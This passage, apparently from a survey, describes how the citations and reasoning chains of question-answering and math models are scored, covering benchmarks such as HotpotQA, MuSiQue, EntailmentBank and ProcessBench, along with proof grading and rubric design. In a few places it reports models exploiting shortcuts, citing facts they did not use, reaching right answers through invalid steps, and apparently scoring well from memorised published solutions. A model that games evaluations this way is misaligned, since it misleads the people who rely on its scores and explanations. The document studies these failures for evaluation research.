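Even with a complete list of gold sets, we could not tell whether a system's citation has anything to do with its answer. Schuff and colleagues (2020) looked through the output of two HotpotQA models and found that the models commonly used facts they did not cite and cited facts unrelated to the answer. The output about the desert around Ghanzi has both faults.

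Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores for this, neither of which needs a gold set. The fact-removal score tests faithfulness. A program deletes up to *k* of the cited sentences, starting with those the model ranks as most relevant, and asks the question again. The share of answers that change is *c*(cited). Repeating this with sentences the model did not cite gives *c*(uncited).

- Fact-removal score = *c*(cited) / (1 + *c*(uncited))

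An ideal system would score 1 by changing its answer whenever it lost a cited sentence and never when it lost an uncited one. With *k* = 4, an improved version of the HotpotQA baseline changed 77.1% of its answers after losing a cited sentence and 16.4% after losing an uncited one, so it scored 0.771 / 1.164, or 0.66. But the formula is lenient, because a system that changed its answer after every deletion, cited or not, would still score 0.5.

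The answer-location score is about where the answer's words come from. If *A* is the number of answers, *I* the number that appear inside the cited sentences and *O* the number that appear only in other sentences, then:

- Answer-location score = *I* / (*A* + *O*)

The same baseline had 67.5% of its answers inside the citation and 11.6% outside, for a score of 0.60. (Some answers come from article titles, which count as neither.) A system can get a near-perfect score by citing everything, so the measure is useless without a check on citation length.

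Schuff and colleagues recruited 40 people to find out which scores matter to users. Each saw 25 questions with answers and citations from one source, and judged whether each answer was right. The sources were the gold annotations, the baseline and two modified models. One of the modified models, Select & Forget, chooses its sentences and erases all the others before it answers. The other is the model from the previous section with an extra training term to tie its evidence to its answer.

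| Model | Joint F1 (%) | Fact removal (%) | Answer location (%) | Gain in users' correct judgements over the baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.5 | 66.2 | 60.5 | – |
| Select & Forget | 50.7 | 75.5 | 70.6 | 9.2 |
| Extra training term | 49.7 | 73.3 | 67.9 | 10.8 |

Joint F1 ranked the three models in the reverse order of how well users could judge their answers. The two new scores did not match the ranking by user judgment either, but they did match the ranking by how often users accepted a wrong answer as right. Users did this least often with Select & Forget.

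Comparing three models is enough to show that a model with a lower joint F1 can be more useful to people, but not enough to validate the new scores. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a score unrelated to usefulness would have a one-in-six chance of ranking them exactly as users did, and the same chance of reversing that order. Schuff and colleagues compared 19 automatic scores with ten measures of user behaviour, so many of the matches they found could be due to chance.

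### Users' ratings of leaderboard systems

A later study by Schuff and colleagues included many more systems: ten from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones, which they made by combining gold, random or exhaustive citations with gold or random answers. They had 75 crowd workers, five for each system. Each worker saw 25 questions and rated, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. At the end they filled in a questionnaire on how usable the system was. These are some of the averages:

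| System | Joint F1 | "Helps me decide" (1–7) | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT | 0.77 | 6.2 | 97.5 |
| AMGN | 0.74 | 5.6 | 86.7 |
| HGN | 0.71 | 6.3 | 90.0 |
| IRC | 0.59 | 6.3 | 83.3 |
| GRN | 0.58 | 5.8 | 68.3 |
| Gold answers, gold sentences | 1.00 | 6.2 | 83.3 |
| Gold answers, all sentences | 0.12 | 5.6 | 85.8 |
| Gold answers, random sentences | 0.00 | 2.4 | 15.8 |
| Random answers, gold sentences | 0.02 | 5.4 | 20.8 |

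Schuff and colleagues compared the automatic scores with the ratings using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of systems two measures rank in the same order. It ranges from −1, when the measures disagree on every pair, to 1, when they agree on every pair. Joint F1 correlated moderately with users' ratings of how well the explanation showed where the answer came from, but most correlations between automatic scores and ratings were below 0.5.

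They also ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together. The first group contained the automatic answer scores and users' ratings of correctness, so those scores seem to measure correctness as intended. The second group contained the evidence scores and joint F1, but no human ratings. The third contained users' ratings of the explanations, joint precision, joint recall and the answer-location score. The exact groups may not be reliable, because joint F1 is in a different group from the joint precision and recall used to calculate it, and only four of 14 statistical methods indicated four groups.

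Most worryingly, joint F1 became a worse guide to users' ratings over time. Across a moving 12-month window of submission dates, its correlation with the ratings fell from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A more mundane explanation is also possible. Five of the ten systems have a joint F1 between 0.71 and 0.77, and if the later submissions are mostly among those five, users would have little difference to notice. Each window contains too few systems to distinguish between the two explanations.

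Five raters per system is also very few. Schuff and colleagues note that users found the gold citations less usable than a display of all 41 or so sentences, but the difference is only 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. With five people each answering four questions on seven-point scales, that is a total difference of three scale steps across 20 answers. The same workers rated the gold citations as more helpful for deciding, 6.2 against 5.6. Raters agreed little on helpfulness (a weighted kappa of 0.30), and noisy ratings weaken every correlation, even for a perfect metric.

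The raters were also crowd workers with nothing at stake, and they reported how helpful an explanation felt. The 2020 study measured whether people judged the answers correctly, which is a better test. All the systems in both studies picked sentences from a short list of paragraphs, so the correlations may not hold for current language models, which write their explanations and add citations.

Large differences in score are still informative. Users clearly disliked random citations, so a very low evidence score indicates a bad explanation, unless the system cited everything. FE2H on ALBERT had the highest joint F1 of the ten real systems and also the highest usability. Between decent systems, a difference of a few points in joint F1 is a poor guide to which one people will find more helpful.

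The answer-location score also had a problem in this study. The system S2G-large scored only 0.12, about the same as random answers, although its answer F1 was 0.80 and its evidence F1 was 0.88. Since most of its answers were right and most of its citations matched the gold ones, the answers are unlikely to have been missing from the citations so often. The scoring program probably failed to match the text of the answers. Users rated S2G-large third among the real systems for usability.

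Schuff and colleagues recommend against using any single score. They would put a system in the top group if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On the human ratings, that group included the system with random answers and gold sentences, because speed and effort were two of the measures and people had rejected its answers quickly and with little effort. Someone still has to decide which measures to include in a ranking like this.

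### Finding the right premises separately

A system can also cite the right premises without connecting them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. The text has only one sentence that mentions the Cold War and only one about a country gaining independence at a stated time. A system can find each sentence separately and cite both without checking that the years match.

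They call this disconnected reasoning, or DiRe, and their test for it goes as follows when a question has two supporting facts:

1. Remove the first fact from the text and record what the system cites and answers.
2. Put it back, remove the second fact, and do the same.
3. Combine the two citations, and keep whichever answer the system was more confident in.

If the combined citation matches the gold set, the system found each fact without the other. With *n* supporting facts, the test covers all 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways of splitting them into two groups and uses the best result.

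Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet, a 2019 language model, to do as well as possible under these conditions on HotpotQA. It found the right paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2% and the right sentences with an F1 of 75.7%, better than the original HotpotQA baseline did with the full text. They also tested a normally trained XLNet model, which had an answer F1 of 71.9%. The test could account for all but 17.5 points of that. The test left about as many points unexplained for an older, much simpler model, so most of the progress between the two came from better shortcuts.

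The test shows only that a system could have found the facts separately, not that it did so when it had the whole text. Trivedi and colleagues also note that the test is unfair to a system that already knows the missing fact, which is surely a much larger problem with today's models. A reader who gets the two right sentences still has a sound argument, however the system found them. The evidence score is misleading only as a measure of reasoning ability, because the same system may fail on a text that mentions two newly independent countries.

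One remedy is to test whether the system can detect a missing fact. Trivedi and colleagues added versions of each question with a supporting fact removed, and gave credit only if the system correctly identified which versions had enough information. With this change, the answer F1 that XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8% to 40.7%.

The other remedy is to write better questions. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue*, a dataset of 24,814 questions, each made by chaining two to four simple ones. They explain why long chains need protection against shortcuts. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *k* steps with probability *p*ᵏ, so at 90% per step it gets through four steps only 66% of the time. If it can guess the answer to the last step without the others more than 66% of the time, it will score higher by skipping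 them.

Trivedi and colleagues therefore removed the earlier answer from each later step and tested whether trained models could still answer it. They discarded the pair if the models succeeded. One HotpotQA question that would have failed this test asks about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The text describes only one person as known for a satirical novel, so a system can answer without identifying the author as Kurt Vonnegut. Only 26.5% of the later steps passed the filter. When the researchers checked the finished dataset with newly trained models, 79.0% would have passed, so perhaps a fifth of the questions still had a usable shortcut.

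The filter made evidence scores informative again, at least for a while. When Trivedi and colleagues trained systems on equal samples of 20,000 questions, the best ones picked HotpotQA's supporting paragraphs more accurately than people did. On MuSiQue, the best system had a paragraph F1 of 79.2%, compared with 93.9% for people. A second version of MuSiQue pairs each question with an unanswerable twin, and a system gets credit only if it correctly classifies both as answerable or unanswerable.

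Researchers still use MuSiQue, but they don't always use its evidence. Each question comes with one supporting paragraph per step, as *ConRAG* (2026) describes. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) scores only the short final answer, by exact match.

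## How is a chain of reasoning steps scored?

A system can cite exactly the right premises and still make a mistake in reasoning from them to the answer. Graders score this reasoning by comparing the chain with a reference chain, judging its steps one by one, or having a program check it as a formal proof.

### Comparing the chain with a reference

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduces EntailmentBank, a dataset built from 1,840 grade-school science questions. Each explanation is a tree whose leaves are known facts and whose root is the question and its correct answer rewritten as one statement. Each step combines sentences below it into a new conclusion. The system receives the correct answer at the start, so its score depends only on the tree.

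Suppose the root is "The wire conducts electricity" and the facts are:

1. Copper is a metal.
2. Metals conduct electricity.
3. The wire is made of copper.

The gold tree combines Facts 1 and 2 into "Copper conducts electricity", then combines that with Fact 3 to reach the root.

The scoring program first pairs each intermediate conclusion in the system's tree with one in the gold tree. It ignores the wording and looks at the leaves underneath, choosing the pair with the highest Jaccard similarity (the number of leaves the two conclusions share, divided by the number that either one uses). It then computes four scores:

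- **Leaves:** the F1 of the system's leaves against the gold leaves.
- **Steps:** an F1 over steps, where a step is correct only if its inputs are exactly those of the gold step.
- **Intermediate conclusions:** an F1 over conclusions, where a conclusion is correct if BLEURT, a trained measure of how close two sentences are in meaning, rates the pair above 0.28.
- **Whole tree:** 1 if everything above is perfect, and 0 otherwise.

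| System's tree | Sound? | Leaves | Steps | Intermediate | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 give "Copper conducts electricity"; adding 3 gives the root | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 give "The wire is made of metal"; adding 2 gives the root | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 give the root in one step | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 give "Copper conducts electricity"; that alone gives the root | No | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

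In the second tree, "The wire is made of metal" shares one leaf out of three with the gold conclusion, which is enough to pair them. But neither step has the gold inputs, so both are marked wrong. The 0 for the intermediate conclusion assumes that BLEURT finds the two sentences dissimilar. The last tree never establishes that the wire is copper, yet it scores higher than two sound trees on steps and on intermediate conclusions.

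Dalvi and colleagues were aware of the problem. When they rated 50 trees by hand, they judged 58% entirely correct, whereas the program's figure was 35.6%. The gap is larger than the sampling error, which is about 14 points either way for 50 trees. They had reduced the risk of alternative proofs by deleting facts similar to the gold ones from the store that systems search. This prevents proofs that use different leaves, but a system can still build a different proof from the same leaves.

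The BLEURT threshold causes errors too. On 300 hand-scored examples, its sensitivity was 0.88 and its specificity 0.80, so it would accept about one in five bad conclusions.

Tree scores still reveal failures that a premise score cannot. When the baseline model had to choose its leaves from 30 sentences, it chose exactly the right ones for 48.8% of questions, but only 25.6% of its trees were perfect. For one question, about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model had the right facts but combined them incorrectly. From "a person is in a dark room" and "a person is looking into ...", it concluded that the person outside can see the one inside, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to explain.

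### Finding the first wrong step

A free-form mathematical solution can be written in too many valid ways to list them all as references. Instead, a checker, which can be a person or a model, reads the solution and judges its steps directly. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models do this. The model is given a problem and a solution divided into steps, and must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none.

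The 3,400 solutions came from twelve open models of the Qwen and Llama families, which answered problems from four sets: GSM8K (grade school), MATH (competitions), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (up to olympiad level). Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first error in each solution, using a reference solution. Three experts read each one, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed, so the benchmark has fewer ambiguous cases than a checker would meet in practice. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that they kept, the first three experts were unanimous only 47.8% of the time.

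If *a* is the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and *b* its accuracy on sound ones, then:

- Score = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Zheng and colleagues call this score F1, though it is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, not of precision and recall. It gives a low score to a checker that always gives the same verdict. On Omni-MATH, Llama 3.3 70B recognised 90.5% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 28.2% of the flawed ones. Its harmonic mean is 43.0, while the plain average would be 59. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also found flawed solutions generally harder to judge than sound ones.

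The annotations also showed how often models from 2024 reached right answers through wrong steps. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Those models are long out of date, so the rates themselves are less useful than their rise with difficulty, which shows that the error rate on easy problems is a poor guide to the error rate on hard ones.

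The best checker in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-mini, with an average score of 87.9, ahead of GPT-4o at 61.9. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) still ranked o1-mini first, well above the paper's own small checker at 75.8. But o1-mini and GPT-4o are the only proprietary models in that comparison, so it doesn't show how current frontier models would score.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. It contains 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps. On the same task, one specialised checker fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Llama's plain average of the two accuracies was 49.4. Together with the 2.5, this implies that it approved almost everything, recognising about 98% of the sound solutions and locating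 the error in about 1% of the flawed ones.

GPT-5 was the best checker, scoring 69.7 for finding the first error and 85.8 for labelling every step. Wang and colleagues, who built the Reasoning Jury, repeated the labelling test with GPT-5.4 in 2026 and got 85.3, so there was no visible progress between the two versions.

Finding the first error in a chain is harder than classifying a single step because the checker must also classify every earlier step correctly. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 correctly classified 94.1% of the steps in synthetic symbolic problems but found the first error in only 82.5% of the chains.

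It is also not always clear whether a doubtful step is an error, because models explore, backtrack and correct themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that a checker without access to the later steps misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases. Giving it those steps reduced the figure to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising detours that later steps justified.

Judging a chain one step at a time is worst at catching missing steps. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, distinguish flaws inside a step from flaws in how the steps fit together, such as a missing step or many redundant ones. The argument for Mara's resit that skips Rule 2 has a missing step. ProcessBench's experts were instructed to count a missing justification as an error, so they had to decide where the missing step should have been.

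### A jury that lists every defect

A single checker's verdict depends on what it happens to notice, so the Reasoning Jury has several language models read the same chain independently. For each defect it finds, a model lists the steps involved, a description, a quotation as evidence, and a severity (neutral, minor, major or fatal). The models are told to drop any criticism that could apply unchanged to a different problem.

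The lists then become one verdict in one of two ways. In consolidation, a model reads the problem, the chain and all the lists, then merges the lists. In deliberation, the jurors argue in turns under a moderator that sees only their discussion, not the problem or the chain. Wang and colleagues limited what the moderator sees to keep it from becoming an extra juror with control over who speaks. A defect goes into the verdict if a majority of jurors endorse it or none contests it.

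One model, Nemotron 3 Super, wrote all 1,920 competition solutions from the first section. They were attempts at the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers, and the model was right 80% of the time.

| Final answer | Defects per attempt | Fatal defects per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Wrong | 4.86 | 2.31 |

Attempts with right answers averaged about one defect each, but the defects were concentrated in about a third of those attempts. Only 505 of the 1,536 had any defect above neutral, compared with 372 of the 384 attempts with wrong answers.

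The jury's instructions also reserve "fatal" for a false rule or fact that a model trained on the text would carry over to other problems. A false theorem can count as fatal even if the final answer is correct, and an arithmetic slip in one step counts as major even if it makes the answer wrong, so the 0.17 is not the rate at which correct answers have invalid arguments.

No person checked the defects flagged in these attempts. On Hard2Verify, which has human labels, a very similar jury flagged 75% of the wrong steps, and about 80% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Attempts that reach the right answer should contain fewer real errors, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of the defects flagged in them. The per-attempt comparison may also exaggerate the contrast between failed and successful attempts, since failed attempts tend to be longer and contain more places to find fault.

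There is some evidence that the descriptions are useful. Wang and colleagues had Nemotron retry the 877 attempts with defects above neutral. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were defective, and 76.2% when also given the descriptions and severities.

The jurors seldom flagged exactly the same steps. On Hard2Verify, keeping only the steps flagged by a majority missed 37% to 62% of the errors, depending on the jury. Pooling every juror's findings worked much better, and beat deliberation in two of six juries. Most of the benefit comes from having several jurors, and deliberation mainly refines the combined list.

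### Proofs that a program can check

A program can replace the reader if the chain is in a formal language, where every step has to follow a fixed rule. The argument about the wire might look like this:

1. If the wire is copper, it is metal. (given)
2. If the wire is metal, it conducts. (given)
3. The wire is copper. (given)
4. The wire is metal. (from 1 and 3)
5. The wire conducts. (from 2 and 4)

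To check line 4, the program confirms that line 1 has the form "if A then B", that line 3 is A, and that line 4 is B. This requires no knowledge of copper and no reference proof. A system could also combine lines 1 and 2 into "if the wire is copper, it conducts" and then use line 3, and a checker with a rule for joining two conditionals would accept that proof. Checking steps this way therefore avoids EntailmentBank's problem with alternative trees.

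Arkoudas and Batzoglou built their benchmark, ProofGrid, on this idea. Most formal languages are hard to write, so a model can fail because of unfamiliar notation. ProofGrid's main language is small enough to explain in a short prompt. In its 15 tasks, models write proofs, check whether given proofs are correct, restore hidden parts and fill gaps. The tasks use abstract logic or simple equations, so remembered facts help little. The checker accepts small deviations in notation and reports the first substantive error, so a typing mistake isn't treated as a bad argument.

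Models' proof-writing scores vary far more than their answer accuracy. On MATH 500, a set of competition problems with short answers, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, they scored 35%, 94% and 49%, respectively. Models with nearly equal answer scores can therefore differ widely in their ability to write a valid proof. The tasks test different skills, though, so these results don't show that the reasoning behind the MATH answers was bad. These are 2025 models, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou also included tasks that none of the 24 models they tested could solve.

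They also found that models often write an inference in a proof and then reject the same inference when given it alone, whereas a checker gives the same verdict in both cases.

Z3 and Lean are two widely used tools for checking richer arguments. Z3 is a solver that, like the theorem prover in Lena's case, can test a step by looking for a contradiction between the premises and the negated conclusion. If it finds a case in which they are all true, that case is a counterexample. On some hard inputs, it finds neither a contradiction nor a counterexample.

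Lean is a language for writing proofs, and its small core program checks each inference against the rules of Lean's logic. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and any assumptions the proof declares, barring a bug in the core. ProofBench, a benchmark by the company Vals AI, scores each proof by whether Lean accepts it. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, with no partial credit, so a proof with one small gap scores 0.

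Neither tool can check whether the formulas mean the same thing as the original text. Suppose someone translates Mara's case for Z3 and enters four absences, overlooking the medical certificate. Z3 will correctly confirm that four is more than a quarter of twelve and that Rule 2 bars her from the resit, so the answer will be wrong even though every step is valid. Similarly, a valid Lean proof can prove an easier theorem than the one in the question.

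Translating a system's written explanation can also make the checker's result wrong, because the checker tests only the translation. The translator, who may be a person or another model, can supply a step that the explanation left out or introduce a mistake that it did not contain. ProofGrid avoids this by posing its problems in formal notation from the start, but it can test only arguments that fit the notation.

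### When later steps build on an early error

Suppose Step 3 of a ten-step solution calculates *x* = 2 when it should be 3, and the seven steps after it use that value correctly. A grader who judges each step on its own would count only Step 3 as wrong, like a teacher who gives marks for correct working after a slip. A stricter grader would also count the seven steps that depend on the error. In ProcessBench, models have to identify only the first error, because Zheng and colleagues considered it debatable whether the later steps are correct.

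| Ten-step solution | Wrong steps, each judged on its own | Wrong steps, errors carried forward | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 is wrong and the rest build on it | 1 | 8 | Step 3 |
| Steps 8, 9 and 10 each contain a new mistake | 3 | 3 | Step 8 |
| Only Step 10 is wrong | 1 | 1 | Step 10 |

The choice reverses the ranking of the first two solutions, because counting the steps that depend on an error makes a single early slip score worse than three separate mistakes near the end.

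Pandit and colleagues chose the strict rule for Hard2Verify because olympiad graders give full marks only to a completely correct solution. Under this rule, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right but produced 4 correct solutions out of 72. The Reasoning Jury has an optional version of the rule in which a step that depends on an earlier error gets the same severity rating as that error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which grades the steps of models that use tools, carries errors forward in its main labels and compares those labels with ones assigned to each step independently.

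The strict rule suits a proof, since a conclusion that depends on a false step has not been proved. It is less suitable for diagnosis, because one misunderstanding can be counted as several errors. Judging each step alone can be too lenient. After a step that contradicts the premises, later steps can be valid but worthless, because anything follows from a contradiction.

Self-correction complicates both rules. If the solver notices in Step 6 that *x* should be 3 and redoes the work, the conclusion no longer depends on the error. *ExComm* (2026) therefore has its checker record both the step that introduces an error and the step, if any, that corrects it.

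Graders can count both the solver's mistakes and the steps those mistakes affect if they record which earlier steps each step uses and whether it follows from them. A program can then trace each error forward and work out which conclusions are still supported. Labels that only mark Steps 3 to 10 as wrong don't show whether the solver made one mistake or eight. Formal proofs and EntailmentBank's trees already contain the links between steps. In ordinary prose, graders usually have to infer these links, and two graders may infer different ones.

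## What should a rubric for reasoning contain?

Marking each step only as right or wrong gives every step equal weight, even though one may contain the main idea of a solution and another a routine sum. A rubric can give steps different numbers of points, and how it divides the points can determine which of two answers scores higher.

### Two answers to one physics question

A 2 kg block slides from rest down a frictionless ramp 5 metres high. At the bottom it hits a second 2 kg block, which is at rest, and the two stick together. How fast do they move after the collision, if *g* is 10 m/s²?

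On the ramp, potential energy turns into kinetic energy, so *mgh* = ½*mv*² and the first block reaches the bottom at 10 m/s. The collision turns some of that energy into heat but leaves the total momentum unchanged. So 2 × 10 = 4*v*, and the blocks move off at 5 m/s. A ten-point rubric might look like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Uses conservation of energy on the ramp | 2 |
| Finds a speed of 10 m/s at the bottom | 1 |
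| Uses conservation of momentum for the collision | 4 |
| Puts the combined mass of 4 kg into the momentum equation | 1 |
| Gives 5 m/s as the answer | 2 |

Suppose two answers both get the ramp right and then continue differently:

- **Answer A:** "Kinetic energy is proportional to mass times speed, and the collision conserves it. The mass doubles, so the speed halves to 5 m/s."
- **Answer B:** "The collision conserves momentum, so 2 × 10 = 4*v* and *v* = 4 m/s."

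Answer A has the right number, but only because two errors happen to cancel. It misses that kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed and that the collision loses half of that energy. Answer B has the right physics but makes a mistake in the last division.

| Marking rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Right | Wrong |
| Rubric above, 7 points to pass | 5, fails | 8, passes |
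| Same rubric, but no points without the right answer | 5, fails | 0, fails |
| Same items, but 2 points for momentum and 4 for the answer | 7, passes | 6, fails |

In the last row, moving two points from the principle to the answer reverses the result, even though the graders judged each item the same way. The pass mark also matters. If an answer needs 7 points out of 10 to pass, it can lose only three, so the four-point momentum item is essential and any other single item is optional. A gate on the answer may suit someone who will act on the number, but it gives Answer B the same score as a blank page.

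This rubric uses separate pass/fail items written for one question, but other designs are possible. A single overall grade lets an expert weigh the argument as a whole, which helps when a solution takes an unexpected route, but a 5 out of 10 doesn't show whether the physics or the arithmetic went wrong. Scales can give credit for a partly correct step, if graders agree on what a 3 means. General criteria such as "each step follows from the last" save the work of writing new items for each question, but they require the grader to know which principle applies to a collision.

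Graders can also start from full marks and deduct points for mistakes. This works well for Answer B, which needs one small correction, but badly for Answer A, because it isn't obvious how many points to deduct for using the wrong principle.

### Seven points for a proof

Mathematical olympiads award up to seven points per problem, and researchers have adopted this scale for proofs by language models. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), the team behind MathArena, used it to grade proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, the American olympiad, within hours of the problems' release. The competition does not publish a marking scheme, so the team wrote its own from solutions it had found online and checked.

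Problem 1 gives two positive whole numbers, *k* and *d*. The task is to prove that for every large enough odd number *n*, all the digits of *nᵏ* in base 2*n* are greater than *d*. The scheme was:

| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Write a formula for each digit | 1 |
| Swap the rounding and remainder operations in the formula, which makes it easy to bound | 3 |
| Prove the bound | 2 |
| Choose a large enough starting point and show that *nᵏ* has at most *k* digits | 1 |

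The step that makes the others easy gets the most points. Two judges marked each solution and could award points for an approach that the scheme did not cover.

Olympiad graders first judge whether a solution essentially works, rather than simply adding up items. According to *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025), a guide to writing olympiad rubrics, they usually start from 7 and deduct points if it does, and otherwise start from 0 and add them. A nearly complete proof may lose one point for omitting an easy step, while a failed attempt earns nothing for including that step. If a failed attempt contains several small observations, it often earns only the points for the best one.

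Most olympiad solutions therefore score either 5 to 7 or 0 to 2. Google DeepMind's IMO-ProofBench, which *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* introduced, simplifies the scale to four grades:

- 7 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 6 for a sound core argument with minor errors or small gaps
- 1 for substantial progress of a kind that the problem's own guidelines list
- 0 for anything less

Answer B would probably get a 6 on this scale and Answer A a 0 or 1. Human experts could still give any whole number of points, but the instructions for the benchmark's model grader allow only the four grades. This simplification loses little precision. On a set of 1,000 proofs marked by humans, a perfect grader limited to the four grades would be off by an average of 3.9% of the scale, or about a quarter of a point.

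The problem-specific guidelines caused more trouble. One model took a new approach to a proof but omitted a necessary condition from its main lemma. The lemma was false as written but easy to repair, and the human expert gave the solution 6 points. The model grader rejected the whole solution, partly because nothing in the guidelines resembled that approach.

Early scores were very low. The best of the eleven models that Petrov and colleagues tested, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven averaged 2 points or less. IMO-ProofBench includes the same six USAMO problems, so four models have scores from both teams:

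| Model | MathArena (%) | IMO-ProofBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 30 | 0 |

MathArena averaged four attempts per problem and Google DeepMind graded one, so luck may explain much of the gap for o3. Luck is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek-R1, because MathArena's judges gave full marks to all four of its proofs for Problem 1. The teams also used different graders and marking schemes, and perhaps different versions of Gemini. Whatever the cause, a model's score on the 2025 USAMO means little unless readers know who graded it.

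On IMO-ProofBench's 30 advanced problems, an experimental version of Gemini Deep Think led in 2025 with 65.7%, while GPT-5 scored 20.0%. Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the older USAMO problems but 11.1% on the 18 new ones that olympiad medallists had written for the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned from published solutions. These scores are now out of date, since Claude Fable 5's proofs for the 2026 international olympiad met a stricter standard that gave no partial credit. Once models write mostly complete proofs, the difference between a 6 and a 7 matters much more than differences in the lower half of the scale.

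### Ten points for a research problem

An explanation of why a polymer conducts electricity can be more or less complete, unlike a proof, which either establishes its theorem or doesn't. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses longer rubrics for its research set, whose public part has 60 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Scientists wrote the questions to resemble parts of doctoral-level research that take at least three to five hours. Each question has its own ten-point rubric, which covers intermediate results as well as the conclusion. GPT-5 marks the responses, and a response counts as successful if it scores at least 7 points.

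One physics question is about waves in a plasma whose electrons have different temperatures along and across the magnetic field. These are some of the items in its rubric:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Keeps only the first two harmonics | 1 |
| Finds the general relation between the wave's frequency and its wavelength | 1 |
| Simplifies that relation for a cold plasma | 1 |
| Derives the condition for the wave to become unstable | 1.5 |
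| Recognises which sign of one term drives the instability | 0.5 |

The guidelines call for independent pass/fail items, but the sample rubrics don't fully comply. The cold-plasma formula follows from the general one, so one algebra mistake can lose both points. This applies the strict rule for carrying errors forward, although no one chose it. One chemistry rubric also gives half points for partial explanations, and another splits a point into thirds.

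Some items reward coverage as much as reasoning. A question about a new polymer gives a point for explaining the choice of catalyst only if the response states that molybdenum catalysts react better with such molecules than ruthenium ones do. A chemist who justified the choice without that comparison would not get the point. The guidelines also require items to state what earns credit, so a false statement loses no points unless an item covers it. This probably favors long responses that mention everything the author might have had in mind.

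GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 both reached 7 points on 25% of attempts. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on FrontierScience's other set, which has olympiad-style questions with short answers, but the two sets differ too much for the gap to measure a weakness in reasoning. Because only attempts that reach 7 points count, a model that earned 6 points every time would score 0%, while one that earned 7 on a quarter of its attempts and nothing on the rest would score 25%. Nobody has measured how often human scientists reach 7. The result also depends on how reliably GPT-5 applies the rubric. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) found considerable room for improvement in the models they tested as graders.

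Rubrics like these take a lot of expert time, so some researchers have models write them. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes pass/fail criteria for each question, each worth positive or negative points. The system keeps a criterion only if some attempts at the question meet it and others don't, and if the correlation between meeting it and getting the final answer right is above 0.2.

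Sheng and colleagues used the rubrics to train models, which improved answer accuracy. But the filter would be a mistake for grading explanations. If most attempts at the collision question resembled Answer A or Answer B, using conservation of momentum would correlate with wrong answers, so the filter would discard the most important item in the rubric.

### One rubric for every question

A general rubric avoids the work of writing items for each question. The Filtered Reasoning Score, which Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, has four criteria, each on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent):

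- **Faithfulness:** the reasoning is consistent and has no hidden shortcuts or leaps.
- **Utility:** each step helps to solve the problem, and the calculations are right.
- **Coherence:** the steps flow smoothly from one to the next.
- **Factuality:** the facts are right and fit the problem.

"Faithfulness" here is a property of the text alone, not faithfulness in the usual sense.

A model grader, GPT-4o-mini, sees the question, the response and the correct answer, and gives the four marks. The score for one response is then:

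- Reasoning score = the average of (mark − 1) / 4 over the four criteria

The next step filters responses by the model's confidence. The model answers every question 16 times, and a program estimates its confidence in each response from the probabilities the model gave to the least likely tenth of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). The final score is the average reasoning score on a sample from the most confident 10% of responses across the benchmark.

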